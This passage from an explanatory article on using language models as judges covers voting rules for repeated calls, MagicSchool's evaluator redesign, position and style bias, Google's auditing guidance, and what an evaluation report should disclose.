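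The test provides little evidence about milder failures. It also included as few as 12 cases for some evaluators, and catching all 12 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5 percent. The precision figures are limited too, because the team tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases and audited the earlier flags partly with fixed rules, whereas people checked all the later ones.

### How much the repeats contributed

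Repeated calls probably accounted for the smaller part of the improvement. In an early round, Rohlfs and colleagues kept the rubrics fixed and compared one call with three calls on three evaluators. Using three calls reduced flags by about 40 percent on average. If the same reduction had applied to all 21 evaluators, about 2,400 of the 4,002 flags would have remained, and precision would have been about 1 percent even if every real failure had still been flagged.

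Five evaluators ended up with a single call, so their improvement came entirely from the rubric and the choice of model. The flag rate of one, which checks whether the language suits a student's grade, fell from 11.3 percent to zero. Two other single-call evaluators, for truncated and malformed replies, flagged 30 of the 43 confirmed failures. The remaining 19 evaluators raised 58 flags, of which 13 were confirmed failures, a precision of 22 percent.

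The team's records also suggest that the rubrics were the main cause, though nobody tested the three changes separately. Under one old rubric, a reply counted as sycophantic if it contained three phrases of excessive praise. The new one requires at least five, and the praise must visibly crowd out the educational content. Such an edit changes what counts as a failure as well as removing noise.

### Matching the voting rule to the costlier mistake

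A unanimous rule suits MagicSchool because false alarms were wasting its analysts' time, but it would be dangerous in a system where a missed failure reaches a user. Suppose each call has a 10 percent chance of flagging a harmless reply and an 80 percent chance of flagging a harmful one.

| Rule | Harmless replies flagged | Harmful replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 10% | 80% |
| Flag if any of three calls fails the reply | 27% | 99% |
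| Flag if at least two of three do | 3% | 90% |
| Flag only if all three do | 0.1% | 51% |

The unanimous rule misses half the harmful replies in this example. This problem doesn't show up in MagicSchool's severe cases because each call almost always flags them. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that the rule would be wrong for front-line moderation, and keep split verdicts in a separate, lower-priority list.

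The opposite rule worked better for a group at the National University of Singapore, whose judges were too lenient. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a "minority veto" that rejects an output if at least 4 of 14 judges call it invalid. The largest error was 2.8 percent with the veto and 14.8 percent with a majority vote. The veto was also less affected by missing replies, which matters because 9.7 percent of the judges' outputs were malformed or absent.

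### Other choices in the setup

Several precautions cost little or nothing, whatever the number of calls:

- Start each item in a fresh context, so that verdicts on earlier items can't influence the next one.
- In pairwise judging, use both orders of the answers. An evaluator who can afford two calls should spend the second on the reversed order, because a repeat in the same order has the same position bias.
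- Allow ties, so that the judge doesn't have to pick a winner between two equally good answers.
- Leave earlier scores and other judges' verdicts out of the prompt, unless the judge's task is to review them.
- Check any rule that permits no exceptions in a separate call, since judges tend to be more lenient about a rule that appears among many others, as Liao and colleagues found.

Reversing the order of the answers addresses only position bias. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik found a position bias of at most 0.04 in five judge models, but a style bias of 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of markdown over plain prose. Giving both answers the same formatting before judging should reduce the style bias, but it is unsuitable if the evaluator wants formatting to count.

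### Google's advice on auditing a judge

Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges in October 2026, and *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises it in three parts.

The guidance starts with a stability check, in which the evaluator has the judge score the same output several times and calculates the variance of the scores. Google treats high variance as a sign that the rubric is too ambiguous. Ambiguity is a sensible first suspicion, but close comparisons and random sampling can produce the same variance even when the rubric is clear.

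The next measure is agreement with human experts, for which Google recommends statistics that correct for chance. If 95 of 100 test answers are acceptable and a judge passes all 100, it agrees with the experts 95 percent of the time. But it misses all five bad answers, and its chance-corrected agreement (kappa) is zero.

Google advises using several judges, with a separate prompt for each criterion and at least two models scoring the same output. A growing gap between the models' scores can show that one model has deteriorated before any person reviews the results. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence that the scores are right, because leading models share many errors.

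The guidance fits single-call judging with occasional repeats as a check, because neither the repeated runs nor the separate judges involve a conversation about the verdict.

Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* suggests having experts label 30 to 50 samples as pass or fail and write down their reasons. That is enough to find a badly misaligned judge but not to choose between two good ones. If a judge agrees with the experts on 90 percent of 40 samples, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points.

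### What a report should state

A judge consists of a model, its settings, a system prompt and a grading prompt, as Chrome for Developers puts it. Anyone who wants to reproduce a result needs all four, as well as the rules that turned the replies into a score. A complete report states:

- the exact model version and the dates of the calls
- the temperature, reasoning effort and output limit, or that the provider's defaults applied
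- the full prompts and rubric, including any examples
- where the items came from, and whether the evaluator also used them to tune the judge
- the number of calls per item, what each call could see, and any rule for stopping early or repeating
- the order of the answers, and the rules for ties and for combining verdicts
- how many replies were unreadable, and whether the software retried them, dropped them or assigned a default
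- how often repeated calls disagreed, and how well the verdicts matched human labels
- the standard error and which sources of variation it covers
- how many setups the evaluator tried before choosing this one

The last item is easy to leave out. If ten setups differ only by random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. An evaluator who reports only that score will therefore overstate how well the setup performs.

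The source of the standard error matters because many published intervals reflect only the variation between reruns of the same items. Messing recalculated the intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for coding agents, to include variation between tasks and between the programs that run the agents. The published intervals had separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, and the new ones separated none.

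Publishing every verdict alongside the average lets readers try other rules for ties or voting without making new calls. Some companies won't publish everything. MagicSchool treats its full rubrics as a trade secret, although Rohlfs and colleagues report the judge model, number of calls, output limit and retry rule for their evaluators. Outsiders can therefore copy the voting rule but can't test how much of the improvement came from the rubrics.
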